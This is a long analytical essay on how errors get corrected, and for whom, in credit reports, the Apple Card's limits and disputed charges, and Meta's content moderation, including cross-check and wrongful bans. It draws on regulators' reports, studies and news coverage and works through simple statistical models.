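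Of the 1,001 participants in the FTC's study, 262 reported at least one material error and 206 got a bureau to change their report, according to *FTC study reports on inaccuracies in consumer credit reports*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. The corrections changed the credit scores of 129 people and moved 52 of them to a different risk tier, which could mean a cheaper car loan. So about one person in five had a verified error, and about one in twenty had an error serious enough to worsen the terms of a loan. Those shares of 208 million people are about 42 million and 10 million.

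"Verified" here means that a bureau changed the report after a dispute. The study would therefore miss errors that the bureaus refused to correct, and it would count an accurate entry as an error if a bureau removed it because nobody confirmed it.

The Utah Legislature's *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports* quotes a more reassuring figure from the same study, that only 2.2% of reports had a material error that could change the price of a loan. Both figures can be right, because most people have three reports. The 2.2% is about 65 reports, spread over 52 people, so most of the serious errors were probably at only one bureau. A borrower whose lender used a different bureau would not have suffered from the error or had a reason to look for it.

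An earlier study by the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC) found fewer serious errors. Disputes raised the score by 25 points or more for just under 1% of the credit files in that study, compared with 2% in the FTC's (PERC, 2017). Much of the difference seems to come from participants who found a possible error and didn't dispute it. If their disputes had gone the same way as everyone else's, the PERC figure would have been 1.9%.

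The FTC study was in effect a police patrol, and its results can be compared with those of the fire alarm, which here is consumer disputes. The Utah comparison cites a 2012 CFPB estimate that between 1.3% and 3.9% of people with active credit had disputed an item with a bureau. Even if every dispute involved a real error, these people would equal only about 6% to 19% of those with a verified error. The comparison is loose because an error can sit in a file for years and the person may dispute it later. Many errors are also too minor to be worth a letter. But most of the errors the FTC found probably came to light because someone went through the reports with the participants.

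### The V.I.P. list

CBS News' *How the Credit Rating Bureaus Favor Celebrities* relays a 2011 *New York Times* report that the three bureaus kept a V.I.P. list of celebrities, politicians, judges and other influential people, who might not know they were on it. Workers in the United States helped the people on the list, and one lawyer told the newspaper that the bureaus usually corrected errors in these people's reports immediately. Other people's disputes went to overseas staff who spent about two minutes on each, and some bureaus paid contractors as little as 57 cents per dispute.

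The newspaper relied on legal documents and on consumer lawyers, who have an interest in making the bureaus look bad. Neither ProPublica's 2026 investigation nor the CFPB's recent reports on the bureaus show whether the list still exists.

If the report was right, the list is a clear example of errors getting fixed for people with an audience. It may also have made everyone else worse off, because a senator who spent a year arguing with a bureau about somebody else's debt might hold a hearing about it, while one whose error disappears in a day has no reason to and may think the system works well. This resembles Hirschman's school example, except that the influential people didn't have to leave to get better service, because the bureaus quietly gave it to them.

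News coverage can sometimes help a private person get a response from a company. Sheppard sued all three bureaus in January 2026, and ProPublica reported that TransUnion settled with her shortly after the news outlet published her story, though the lawsuit may have mattered more than the article. Equifax and Experian were still contesting the case at that point. In another case, ProPublica contacted Wells Fargo about Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas whose mortgage history had vanished from his credit reports. The bank apologised to him and promised to investigate.

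### Who gets money back

A few stories can't show how much advantage an articulate or well-connected person has. In *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, Haendler and Heimer (2025) used confidential data on nearly two million complaints that people had filed with the CFPB since 2014. They studied which complainants get money back, whereas Raval had studied which fraud victims complain. Successful complaints yielded an average of $1,470.

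Haendler and Heimer found little evidence that the result depended on which company a person complained about. The complexity of the product and the way people complained both mattered. Consumers with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents, and companies responded better to complaints with these features. Someone with an equally good case who described the problem vaguely and didn't name a sum would be less likely to get paid.

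The CFPB systematically screened companies' responses and sent them confidential reports on the deficiencies it found, which let the researchers measure the effect of scrutiny. Scrutiny increased restitution, but better-off consumers gained disproportionately. This may be because companies under scrutiny look harder at the complaints they receive, and a complaint with a clear request and documents attached is the easiest to grant.

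*The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (Haendler and Heimer, 2021), an earlier version of the research, supports a slightly different conclusion. It reported that complaints from low-income and African American zip codes were 30% less likely to end in restitution. The gap barely existed under the Obama administration and grew substantially under the first Trump administration. If the CFPB was less demanding under Trump, this would suggest that oversight had been protecting poorer complainants. The later finding is stronger evidence on this point because it concerns reviews of particular companies, whereas much else changed between the two administrations.

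Haendler and Heimer measured monetary relief, which credit bureaus almost never give. In 2025, companies closed 0.02% of credit reporting complaints with monetary relief. Clear requests and good documents probably also help people get a report corrected, but the study doesn't show this, and Sheppard had plenty of documents.

According to Ballard Spahr's *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025), both researchers suggested flagging badly expressed but potentially valid complaints for a second look.

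### Three bureaus after January 2025

The closest thing to a measure of correction for credit reports is the relief rate, the share of complaints that a company closes by giving the consumer money or another remedy. For a bureau, the remedy is usually a change to the report. The company chooses which category to report for its response. If it gives no relief, it can close the complaint with an explanation or send an "administrative response", for instance because it suspects fraud or an unauthorised third party.

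The CFPB seems to have raised relief rates before. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), all three bureaus began giving mostly administrative responses in 2021. In 2022 the agency published a critical report and guidance on what it called shoddy investigations, and that year all three went back to addressing most complaints. ProPublica found that relief rates under the Biden administration rose to about ten times their 2020 level. Most of those who benefited were ordinary complainants with no audience, which counts against the idea that only the well-connected get their errors fixed.

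In February 2025 the new Trump administration put Russell Vought in charge of the CFPB, and he ordered it to stop nearly all its work. By then the three credit bureaus were in different legal positions.

| Bureau | Relief rate, from ProPublica's analysis | Position with the CFPB |
|---|---|---|
| Experian | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 | Sued over dispute handling shortly before the change of administration; the case was still active in March 2026 |
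| TransUnion | Steady for years, then roughly half as high by October 2025 | The agency approved an action in July 2024 but never brought it |
| Equifax | No similar decline | Consent order in January 2025, with a $15 million payment |

Equifax's consent order, a legally binding settlement, required the company to improve its dispute process. Among other things, it could not rely on faulty information from creditors and had to stop automatically dismissing repeated disputes from the same person. Equifax had about a year to make many of the changes and must comply for another five years.

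Credit bureaus may correct errors only when a regulator can punish them, but the bureaus say that the complaints have changed. According to them, automated bots and credit-repair firms, which charge customers to challenge negative entries, now submit large numbers of complaints to get accurate information removed. Experian says it investigates "all legitimate" complaints, and in July 2025 it argued that the vast majority of recent ones were illegitimate.

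Complaints have certainly multiplied. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024 and about 352,000 in 2019. Some 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting, and 5.1 million of those named one of the three bureaus. (These are complaints, not people. One person can complain about up to four companies in a single session.)

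Complaints about the three bureaus have roughly doubled since 2024, from 2.5 million to 5.1 million. If all the added complaints were junk and a bureau kept fixing the same number of genuine errors, its relief rate would fall by about half. This could account for a fall like TransUnion's. At Experian, it would take the rate from 20% to about 10%, and complaints would have to grow more than twentyfold for dilution alone to bring the rate below 1%. The number of Experian complaints ending in relief also fell, according to the CFPB's 2025 report, and extra junk complaints should not have reduced that number unless they overwhelmed the staff.

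The timing of TransUnion's drop doesn't fit dilution especially well either. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that monthly credit reporting complaints rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to a peak of more than 460,000 in October 2025. TransUnion's rate held fairly steady through much of that increase, then dropped within months. The company told ProPublica that it had changed how it handles complaints from third parties and now sends those with too little documentation to an internal channel. The lower rate therefore followed from a company decision, though junk complaints may have prompted it.

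Equifax's responses are harder for the bureaus to explain, because it received a similarly large number of complaints. For example, when one anonymous Texan complained about a fraudulent account that stayed on their report, Equifax gave relief but TransUnion and Experian did not.

The bureaus also disagreed about what counted as abuse. In 2025 companies returned about 470,000 complaints to the CFPB on suspicion of fraud, and one bureau made more than 90% of those returns, or at least 420,000. The CFPB doesn't name the bureau. Experian is a reasonable guess because its use of administrative responses had been rising, but 420,000 would be only about a quarter of its complaints if the three bureaus received similar numbers.

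The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) dismiss claims of a flood of abusive complaints partly because companies flagged only about 3% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from an unauthorised third party. That figure probably underestimates abuse, since a credit-repair firm can coach customers to file in their own names. But the CFPB found in 2022 that the bureaus used "speculative criteria" to decide that a third party was involved, so some of the complaints they rejected were probably genuine.

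### What the relief rate leaves out

A more basic problem with the relief rate is that companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief, as the CFPB acknowledged in June 2026. According to the agency's annual report, the most common mistake in choosing a category was to record an "explanation" when the consumer had received relief. Part of the fall in Experian's rate could therefore come from a change in how it labeled its responses. If relabeling explained the whole decline, Experian could easily have told ProPublica so, but it didn't answer specific questions about it.

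The CFPB also points out that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. As a share of complaints about the bureaus, relief fell from about 52% to 41%, so each complainant's chances got worse on average. But the number of corrections rose by about 60% in the year enforcement collapsed, which suggests the bureaus haven't simply stopped fixing reports.

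Relief can also make a credit report less accurate. If the bureaus received similar numbers of complaints and Experian granted relief in almost none of its cases, Equifax and TransUnion must have granted it in about 60% of theirs. Some of that relief may have removed true information about unpaid debts. This would be the leniency that Prendergast's model predicts, since borrowers won't complain when a real default disappears from their record. A lender that later makes a bad loan probably won't trace it to the deleted entry.

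So Experian may have refused too many corrections, and Equifax may have granted too many. To find out, someone would have to repeat the FTC's study on a sample of complaints, checking the underlying debts independently of the bureau's answer.

Enforcement is the most convincing explanation for the difference between the bureaus, but the evidence is limited to three companies and one consent order, which did not specifically mention CFPB complaints. Experian faced a federal lawsuit over its dispute handling throughout 2025, yet its relief rate fell the furthest. A binding order with five years of compliance may matter more than a lawsuit from an agency whose leadership is trying to dismantle it.

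### Complaints written with AI

Software has made it much easier to complain. The CFPB attributes the growth in complaints partly to AI tools and AI agents, and partly to credit-repair firms and social media influencers who encourage followers to file. It doesn't estimate how many complaints each produced.

Chatbots probably help some people complain. If companies pay more attention to complaints with clear requests and strong wording, a chatbot can supply both to someone who writes poorly or has never dealt with a bank's legal department. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) summarises research by Sang and Bae, who found that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints and that AI-assisted complaints are more likely to succeed. Their evidence includes experiments as well as observation, which matters because people who think of using ChatGPT might also be better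 at pursuing a complaint in other ways.

However, a chatbot can't produce a letter from a loan manager, and although chatbots help each complainant, they may harm complainants as a group. An overseer has more reason to believe an interested party who has gone to some trouble to report, as people once did by spending an hour on a careful letter. When anyone can produce the same letter in seconds, and a credit-repair firm can produce thousands, a bureau can no longer use the letter to distinguish a person with a real error from a person who wants a real debt removed. The bureau then has an excuse, and sometimes a good reason, to treat both people's letters as junk.

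The CFPB's 2025 report found responses that a credit bureau had sent more than 1,000 times in identical or nearly identical form. In the most recent months the report covers, each bureau took more than 50 days on average to respond.

### Changes to the complaint system in 2026

The CFPB responded to the surge in complaints partly by making them harder to file. On 27 January 2026 the bureaus' trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association, asked the CFPB to tell people to contact a bureau first. About a week later the agency added three warning pages to its complaint form. Consumers had to attest that they had already disputed the problem with the bureau and waited 45 days. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers*, the agency warned on these pages that people who complain too early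 impede the system for others.

The association says the notices are necessary to stop misuse and points out that the portal briefly carried a similar one around 2012. The National Consumer Law Center argues that no law requires people to dispute first, and that for many problems a dispute makes no sense. About 30% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 were about improper use of a report, such as a company looking at it without permission, rather than a wrong entry. The notices may also deter people with valid complaints, as the one on the FTC's old form probably did.

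Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026) describes further changes that the agency announced on 24 June 2026. People who create online accounts must verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and third parties must disclose their role. The agency also planned to check postal addresses. These steps should stop some bots, but they will also stop some people who share a phone or have no stable address. The CFPB did not estimate how many people this would affect.

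A new manual for companies sets out when to use each closure category, which should eventually make the bureaus' relief rates comparable. But a change in the rates after June 2026 may reflect only the new definitions.

The agency was also considering a new response that would let bureaus return a complaint if the consumer hadn't disputed the entry first. That would depend on the bureaus' records of who had disputed, which differ widely. From 2024 to mid-2025, consumers said they had already disputed the problem in around 90% of the relevant complaints. Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of its cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure was usually slightly higher than the consumers'. If the bureaus relied on those records, Equifax and TransUnion could return most of these complaints and Experian almost none.

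The last change limited what outsiders can see. For more than a decade, consumers could choose to have the CFPB publish their complaints in their own words. The agency announced on 14 August 2026 that it would stop publishing these narratives, according to *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026). Its reason, quoted in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers* (Jacobs, 2026), was that the narratives were "a less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences".

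This is a fair description of the data. Raval's fraud cases show how badly complaints can misrepresent the people harmed, and complaints copied from a credit-repair firm's template don't describe anyone's own experience. But an unrepresentative story can still reveal a fault that nobody had thought to look for, and Jacobs, a data reporter at ProPublica, had repeatedly used the narratives to find and illustrate such problems. The narratives also gave people with no followers, lawyer or senator a small chance of reaching an audience, as the anonymous Texan who got relief from only one bureau did.

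## The Apple Card discrimination complaint of 2019

A person with enough followers can publicize a complaint without a government database. On 7 November 2019, David Heinemeier Hansson, a Danish software developer who created the web programming tool Ruby on Rails, began complaining on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's. Apple had launched this credit card for iPhone users in August with the bank Goldman Sachs, which decided who got a card and how much they could borrow. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property jointly, so he concluded that the algorithm was sexist.

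Jamie Heinemeier Hansson had already tried customer service before her husband's tweets. In *About the Apple Card* (2019), she wrote that she had no debts, had never paid late and had a higher credit score than he did. Apple Card representatives told her it was "just the algorithm" and gave her no way to make her case. After the tweets, a manager who knew about them told her that her limit would rise to match her husband's, again without any real explanation.

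Telford (2019), in *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs*, describes what happened that weekend. On Saturday 9 November Linda Lacewell, the head of New York's financial regulator, announced an investigation. Early on Sunday Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak posted that his credit limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets. Dozens of others shared similar stories. On Sunday evening Goldman replied that it assessed each person's income and creditworthiness individually and did not consider gender.

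According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), Goldman looked again at both wives' files and raised their limits to match their husbands' within days. It also stopped requiring new customers to wait six months before appealing their limits. The two increases were individual corrections, if the original limits were mistakes at all. Ending the wait was closer to a systemic correction, because it also helped customers without a social media following.

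Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied 17,984 tweets from four campaigns against algorithms, including the one about the Apple Card. They concluded that spreading the story and expressing outrage seemed more important than careful hypotheses and evidence for getting a response from companies and governments. But they chose four prominent campaigns, so their study can't show how often companies act on complaints that nobody spreads.

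### What the regulator tested

The stories on Twitter couldn't show whether the card treated women worse than men. Wieczner and Morris (2019), in *The Apple Card’s Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women’s Credit Limits*, reported a case in which the woman got the higher limit. Wieczner had a limit of $20,000, and her husband, who applied at her request, got $7,500, although their credit scores were virtually identical.

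Suppose 100,000 couples apply for a card and one couple in 500 gets credit limits that differ tenfold, equally often in either direction. Then 100 wives would have a tenth of their husband's limit. They could easily fill a Twitter thread about sexism, even though the card treated men and women alike.

The New York investigators could look at everyone. They obtained Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints, and used regression, a standard statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other respects. A simple version of such a test is

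credit limit = a + b × woman + c × credit record + error,

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and "credit record" stands for factors such as income, debt and missed payments. The number b is then the average difference in limit between women and men with the same record. With this many people, even a small difference would stand out. If limits typically varied by $5,000 among people with similar records, and half the applicants were women, the standard error of b would be about $16.

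The New York Department of Financial Services announced its results on 23 March 2021, according to Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021). The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of disparate treatment (intentional use of sex or another prohibited characteristic) or unlawful disparate impact (unequal results from a neutral policy). It did not publish its equation or estimates, so outsiders can't check how small a difference it could have ruled out.

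The department also asked Goldman to explain its decisions about the people who had complained to the department of discrimination. In every case, the bank identified lawful factors such as credit scores, debts or missed payments. Many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms, but lenders assess each applicant's own record. The spouses typically had different credit scores, and often only one was named on the mortgage or had several cards.

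Some had probably relied on being an "authorised user", someone who can spend on another person's card but isn't generally responsible for the debt. Lenders may give less weight to credit history from being an authorised user. The Apple Card didn't allow authorised users at the time, so a spouse who wanted to use the card had to apply alone.

### Criticism of Goldman's service

The department did criticise how Goldman treated its customers. US law required lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit, so people surprised by their limits had little idea what had caused them. Goldman could explain its decisions when a regulator asked, and the department thought that explaining them to customers could have avoided some of the confusion. It also thought the bank, under pressure to meet a launch date, had been unprepared for applicants' surprise. Goldman quickly dropped the six-month wait,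 which showed that it could have reviewed limits sooner.

During the investigation, Apple and Goldman published an explanation of how they assess applications. In June 2020 they started a programme that gives some rejected applicants steps to improve their credit. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved for a card. The programme didn't correct any decision that the department had found to be wrong, but it helped people who were much less prominent than the Heinemeier Hanssons.

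Almost everyone who complained to the department did so because the result surprised them, given their earlier experience of applying for credit. Someone used to refusals would have had less reason to suspect a mistake. This is the "naming" problem that Felstiner and colleagues described, so the complaints came mostly from people with good access to credit.

### What the test could miss

Goldman's defence that it did not know applicants' sex drew criticism. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) calls this an argument for "fairness through unawareness". Sarah Myers West, then a researcher at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that patterns of inequality can influence a decision even when applicants never state their sex or race. The regression in the later New York report partly addresses these criticisms, since it looked at results as well as inputs. But it compared women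 with men who had the same credit record, so it could not show whether the record itself was a fair predictor of repayment.

A hypothetical bank offers $4,000 of credit for every account in the applicant's own name. A husband with five accounts gets $20,000. His wife, who has one account and otherwise uses his cards, gets $4,000. A man with one account would also get $4,000, so b is zero and the bank passes the test. But if the wife is as likely to repay as her husband, the bank has underestimated her. Something like this may have happened with the Apple Card. Goldman said that in many cases people had surprisingly low limits because their existing cards were supplements to a spouse's account.

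An auditor could look for this kind of error by comparing how men's and women's loans turned out. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) did this for a different lender, an online platform, and found that loans to women were more profitable than loans to men. This suggests that the platform overestimated women's risk compared with men's. A profit test can't detect every form of discrimination either, and the obvious remedy, a model that takes gender into account, would break the law. The Apple Card was 11 weeks old when Heinemeier Hansson complained, but by March 2021 Goldman had well over a year of repayments to examine. The New York report does not mention such a comparison.

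The department also didn't explain how it knew which applicants were women, since Goldman said it did not ask. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, reviewed 15 legal actions, including the Apple Card inquiry, and identified missing information about protected groups as a general problem. If investigators guess sex from first names and get a share m of each group wrong, the measured difference between two equally large groups shrinks to 1 − 2m of its true size. With 5% wrong guesses, the difference would look 10% smaller, so such errors are unlikely to have hidden a large gap.

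The report also did not settle the case that started the inquiry. The Heinemeier Hanssons were almost certainly not among the 400,000 New York applicants, because they lived in a community property state and New York isn't one. The department explained why couples in general got different limits, but it never published the reason for Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's limit.

The department warned that its result did not disprove unequal access to credit, because lawful credit scores can carry the effects of past discrimination. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule, effective from 21 July 2026, that removes disparate impact, the standard used to test for such effects, from the federal regulation on equal credit. The NCLC objects that the standard had been in place for about 50 years.

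### The disputed charges

Another fault in the Apple Card was already harming customers when Heinemeier Hansson posted. Cardholders can dispute a charge for something they didn't buy or never received. The bank must normally acknowledge a written dispute within 30 days, investigate, and give its decision within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The CFPB's order *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (23 October 2024) found that Goldman missed at least one of these deadlines for about 167,000 disputes between August 2019 and at least December 2021.

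In tens of thousands of other claims about unauthorised charges, the bank held customers liable without investigating properly. It also reported hundreds of people to credit bureaus over charges they were still disputing, which gave them a second error to contest.

According to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2024), Apple added a second form to its reporting tool in June 2020, which customers had to complete after they had described the problem and pressed send. If a customer didn't complete it, Apple did not forward the dispute to the bank, and neither Apple nor the bank told the customer that nobody would investigate. This happened tens of thousands of times up to at least July 2021.

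The agency also found that the companies had misled customers about interest-free instalments for Apple devices. Customers expected their purchases to qualify automatically, but they had to choose the instalment plan at checkout, and thousands complained that they had been charged interest. The misleading checkout process lasted from December 2019 until at least July 2020, despite tens of thousands of complaints about enrolment. The two credit limits were raised much faster, although changing a checkout page may be harder.

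The CFPB ordered Goldman to pay at least $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty, and Apple to pay a $25 million penalty. Neither company admitted the findings. According to Banking Dive, Apple said it strongly disagreed with the agency's description of its conduct and had worked with Goldman to fix "inadvertent issues" years earlier.

### How the failure came to light

A presentation to Goldman's board on 16 August 2019, four days before the launch, described the disputes system as "not fully ready". Goldman went ahead under a contract that let Apple seek $25 million for each 90-day delay the bank caused.

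Goldman disclosed the CFPB's investigation in a quarterly filing in 2022. FinTech Futures' *CFPB investigating Goldman Sachs over credit card practices* quotes the bank's list of the practices under examination, which included "billing error resolution". The orders do not explain what prompted the inquiry. CBS News also found the cause unclear, but noted that the CFPB's database held hundreds of complaints about Goldman since 2019, some of them about refunds and disputed charges. iMore's *Overwhelming Apple Card success may have lead to Goldman Sachs probe* relays a CNBC report that disputed charges were the biggest source of the complaints regulators were focusing on. Ordinary complaints therefore probably helped prompt the inquiry, without any single famous complainant.

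If the database held fewer than 1,000 complaints about Goldman, it held less than one for every 167 disputes the bank mishandled. Yet the customers in those disputes had all complained once already, because a dispute is itself a complaint. They had noticed the error, blamed somebody and asked for a remedy. The process failed at the next step, when Goldman or Apple should have heard them.

Part of the CFPB's order reduces customers' need to complain again. If Goldman fails to acknowledge a written dispute in time, it must credit the customer with the disputed amount. For many older disputes that Goldman had rejected, however, the order requires only a notice that the decision may have been wrong. Customers then have 120 days to ask for another investigation, so those who miss the notice or have given up on the dispute get nothing from this part of the remedy.

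The CFPB terminated Apple's order early, on 22 September 2025, and waived any alleged non-compliance, according to the agency's *Apple Inc*. Apple had paid its penalty, but Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* (2025) reports that monitoring due to last five years ended after less than one. Goldman's order was still active on 23 September, and the CFPB's page on the Goldman case listed no termination as of July 2026.

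### Loudness and seriousness

Heinemeier Hansson's complaint was useful even though the regulator did not uphold his claim of discrimination. It led to a better appeals process and an audit of nearly 400,000 applications, which no customer could have carried out. His wife made no progress until he tweeted, which supports the suspicion that having an audience helps get a complaint resolved. She drew the same conclusion, writing that "rich people nearly always get their way".

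The attention a complaint gets is a poor measure of how common or serious the error is. New York announced its investigation two days after the first tweets and found no unlawful discrimination. The failures in handling disputes affected far more people than had complained on Twitter, but the federal order came more than five years after those failures began. Myers West gave another example in 2019, a healthcare algorithm that had steered Black patients away from care for years before researchers noticed.

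A widely publicised complaint can also lead investigators to the wrong part of a system. New York's Department of Financial Services examined the Apple Card for 16 months, interviewing customers and criticising the service they received. Goldman was mishandling disputed charges throughout that time, but the department's report does not mention the problem. The department was investigating discrimination in lending, so it had no particular reason to look at disputed charges, and nobody with a following as large as Heinemeier Hansson's had complained about one.

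## Wrongful removals and bans on Facebook and Instagram

Heinemeier Hansson could complain about Goldman on Twitter because Goldman didn't control his account there. When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans people by mistake, they often lose the followers they would have complained to. Those whose complaints are still heard usually have another way to reach the public or the company, so bans are a good test of how much an audience helps in getting a mistake fixed.

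### From automated flag to appeal

Moderation usually starts with a classifier, software that estimates whether a post breaks a rule. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions independently, describes this first step in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). Classifiers leave a post up, take it down or send it to a human reviewer.

Users who break the rules collect strikes, and past certain thresholds Meta limits what their accounts can do or disables them. Meta bans some accounts without waiting for strikes to build up, for instance when software flags an account as a suspected bot or fraudster. The user gets a notice with an appeal button and a deadline. If the appeal fails, Meta may refuse any further review.

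Users have few options after that. The Oversight Board takes only a small number of cases. Users in the European Union can go to an independent dispute body, and anyone with enough money can sue. Otherwise, they have to find someone at Meta who will look at their case, perhaps through a journalist or a politician.

Meta also looks for its own mistakes after it has removed posts. A case document in the CYRILLA database of digital rights law describes a queue for posts that the company may have removed wrongly. Each post's place in the queue depends on a score based on how likely the removal was to be a mistake, how sensitive the topic is, how many views the post would probably get and who posted it. Reviewers work through the queue only as far as their capacity allows. If 10,000 posts join it and reviewers have time for 1,000, they may never reach a post from someone with 100 followers, even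 if its removal was probably wrong.

### Extra review for prominent accounts

Meta also gave some prominent users protection before any removal. Under a programme called cross-check, it kept a list of accounts, and when its systems flagged a post from one of them, the post stayed up until people had reviewed it further. Using documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2021 that the programme had included at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program* quotes the newspaper as saying that the system exempted high-profile users "from some or all" of the rules.

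Facebook's own staff had already objected. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential 2019 review, which found that favouritism towards these users was widespread and "not publicly defensible". Ordinary users could hardly have complained about this, since they didn't know who was on the list. The practice came to light because an employee leaked documents.

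Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, gave its reason for the programme in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). He argued that correct decisions about highly visible accounts matter more because more people could see the result. His examples included journalists reporting from war zones and activists drawing attention to violence.

This is a good argument for reviewing such posts quickly and carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving them up in the meantime. Suppose a flagged post has a probability p of really breaking the rules, and would get N views while it waits for review. Let h be the harm from one view of a post that breaks the rules, and b the benefit from one view of a post that doesn't. On average, leaving the post up costs p × h × N, and hiding it costs (1 − p) × b × N. Leaving it up is better when

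(1 − p) × b > p × h.

The number of views cancels out. If p is 0.4 and h is twice b, the company should hide the post whether it would get 100 views or 50 million. A large audience raises the cost of both mistakes equally. (The value of a view may differ between accounts, of course. A president's statement may matter more to each reader than a singer's holiday photo.)

Cross-check reviews were also slow. The Oversight Board reported in December 2022 that Meta took more than five days on average to decide on posts from listed users. In the United States the average was 12 days, and one decision took 222 days. Posts tend to get most of their views early, so harmful material from famous accounts stayed up when it could do the most damage. PBS's *Meta oversight board says VIP moderation system needs major overhaul* attributes the delays to up to five separate checks.

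The Board also criticised how Meta chose the accounts. Meta had clear criteria for business partners and government leaders, but journalists and civil society groups had no clear way to get on the list. Listed users' posts went to reviewers who could apply every exception in the rules, while other people's posts were much less likely to reach such reviewers. The Board concluded that the programme seemed designed to serve business interests more than human rights. Meta could not show that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

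Meta replied in March 2023 to the Board's 32 recommendations. It agreed to carry out 11 fully and 15 in part, was still assessing one, and declined five. Meta promised to eliminate the backlog, to separate business accounts from public-interest ones where possible, and to ask outside groups whom to protect. It refused to let users apply for the list or to mark listed accounts publicly, arguing that this would help people attack the accounts or manipulate the system. Meta said it already removed the most severe kinds of harmful posts while they waited for review.

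Some of the changes helped people who were not on any list. From late 2021, software also selected posts for extra review based on their content. By December 2022, posts from all three billion users were eligible, and Meta later said that posts selected this way made up the vast majority of posts in cross-check. But only listed users received the extra review automatically.

In early 2022 Meta also introduced "technical corrections", which stop its systems from enforcing a rule against certain accounts. Its example was reputable publishers who post so often that the spam classifier mistakes them for spammers. The correction covers only the chosen accounts, so a little-known blogger who posted as often would still be mistaken for a spammer.

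### Waiting for users to report

On 7 January 2025, Meta narrowed its automated searches for rule-breaking to illegal material and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. It would act on less severe violations only after someone reported the post. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, might have been mistakes.

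Meta partly replaced automated searches for violations with user reports or, in McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, a police patrol with a fire alarm. This should reduce wrongful removals, because software no longer takes down a mild joke that nobody minded. But members of a closed group may never report an insult they all enjoy, even if the person it describes would object. Users can also file false reports against people they dislike.

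Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The drop could reflect fewer removals rather than better judgement, since removing half as many posts at the same accuracy also halves the number of mistakes. Later in 2025, Meta said that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Up to one removal in ten on Facebook and about one in eight on Instagram could therefore have been wrong, which is within the range Meta had estimated for December 2024.

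Meta publishes estimates of the "prevalence" of harmful content, which is the share of all views that go to posts breaking a given rule. The estimates come from a sample of views, so they don't depend on complaints. Between the same two quarters, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 6–7 views per 10,000 to 7–8, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 6–7 to about 9. Meta said both increases were partly due to a spike in such posts, and that its effort to reduce mistakes also contributed to the second.

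Average prevalence can hide a large increase in harm to a small group. AFP's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) reports a watchdog's finding that violent threats against lawmakers of both parties quadrupled. Politics may also have become angrier in that time, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the rise came from Meta's eased moderation.

Outsiders can also look for missed violations without waiting for a report. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes a test in which the organisation submitted 15 advertisements to Facebook before Brazil's October election, 14 of which contained disinformation. Amnesty concluded that Meta had failed to catch such ads. The test provides little evidence about the January 2025 policy because it examined how Meta screens ads, not ordinary posts.

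### Accounts restored after reporters asked

In 2025 many users said that Meta had banned them after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. That July, the BBC reported on three people whose accounts Meta had permanently disabled, then restored shortly after reporters raised their cases. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that people lost photos and business data and feared a visit from the police. Someone accused of child sexual exploitation also has a strong reason not to complain in public.

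Meta acknowledged some errors but denied a widespread problem. According to a *Guardian* report quoted in Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?*, the company said that wrongful suspensions had not increased and that the number of people complaining did not indicate otherwise. Complaint numbers can't establish whether wrongful suspensions increased, and outsiders had no other evidence.

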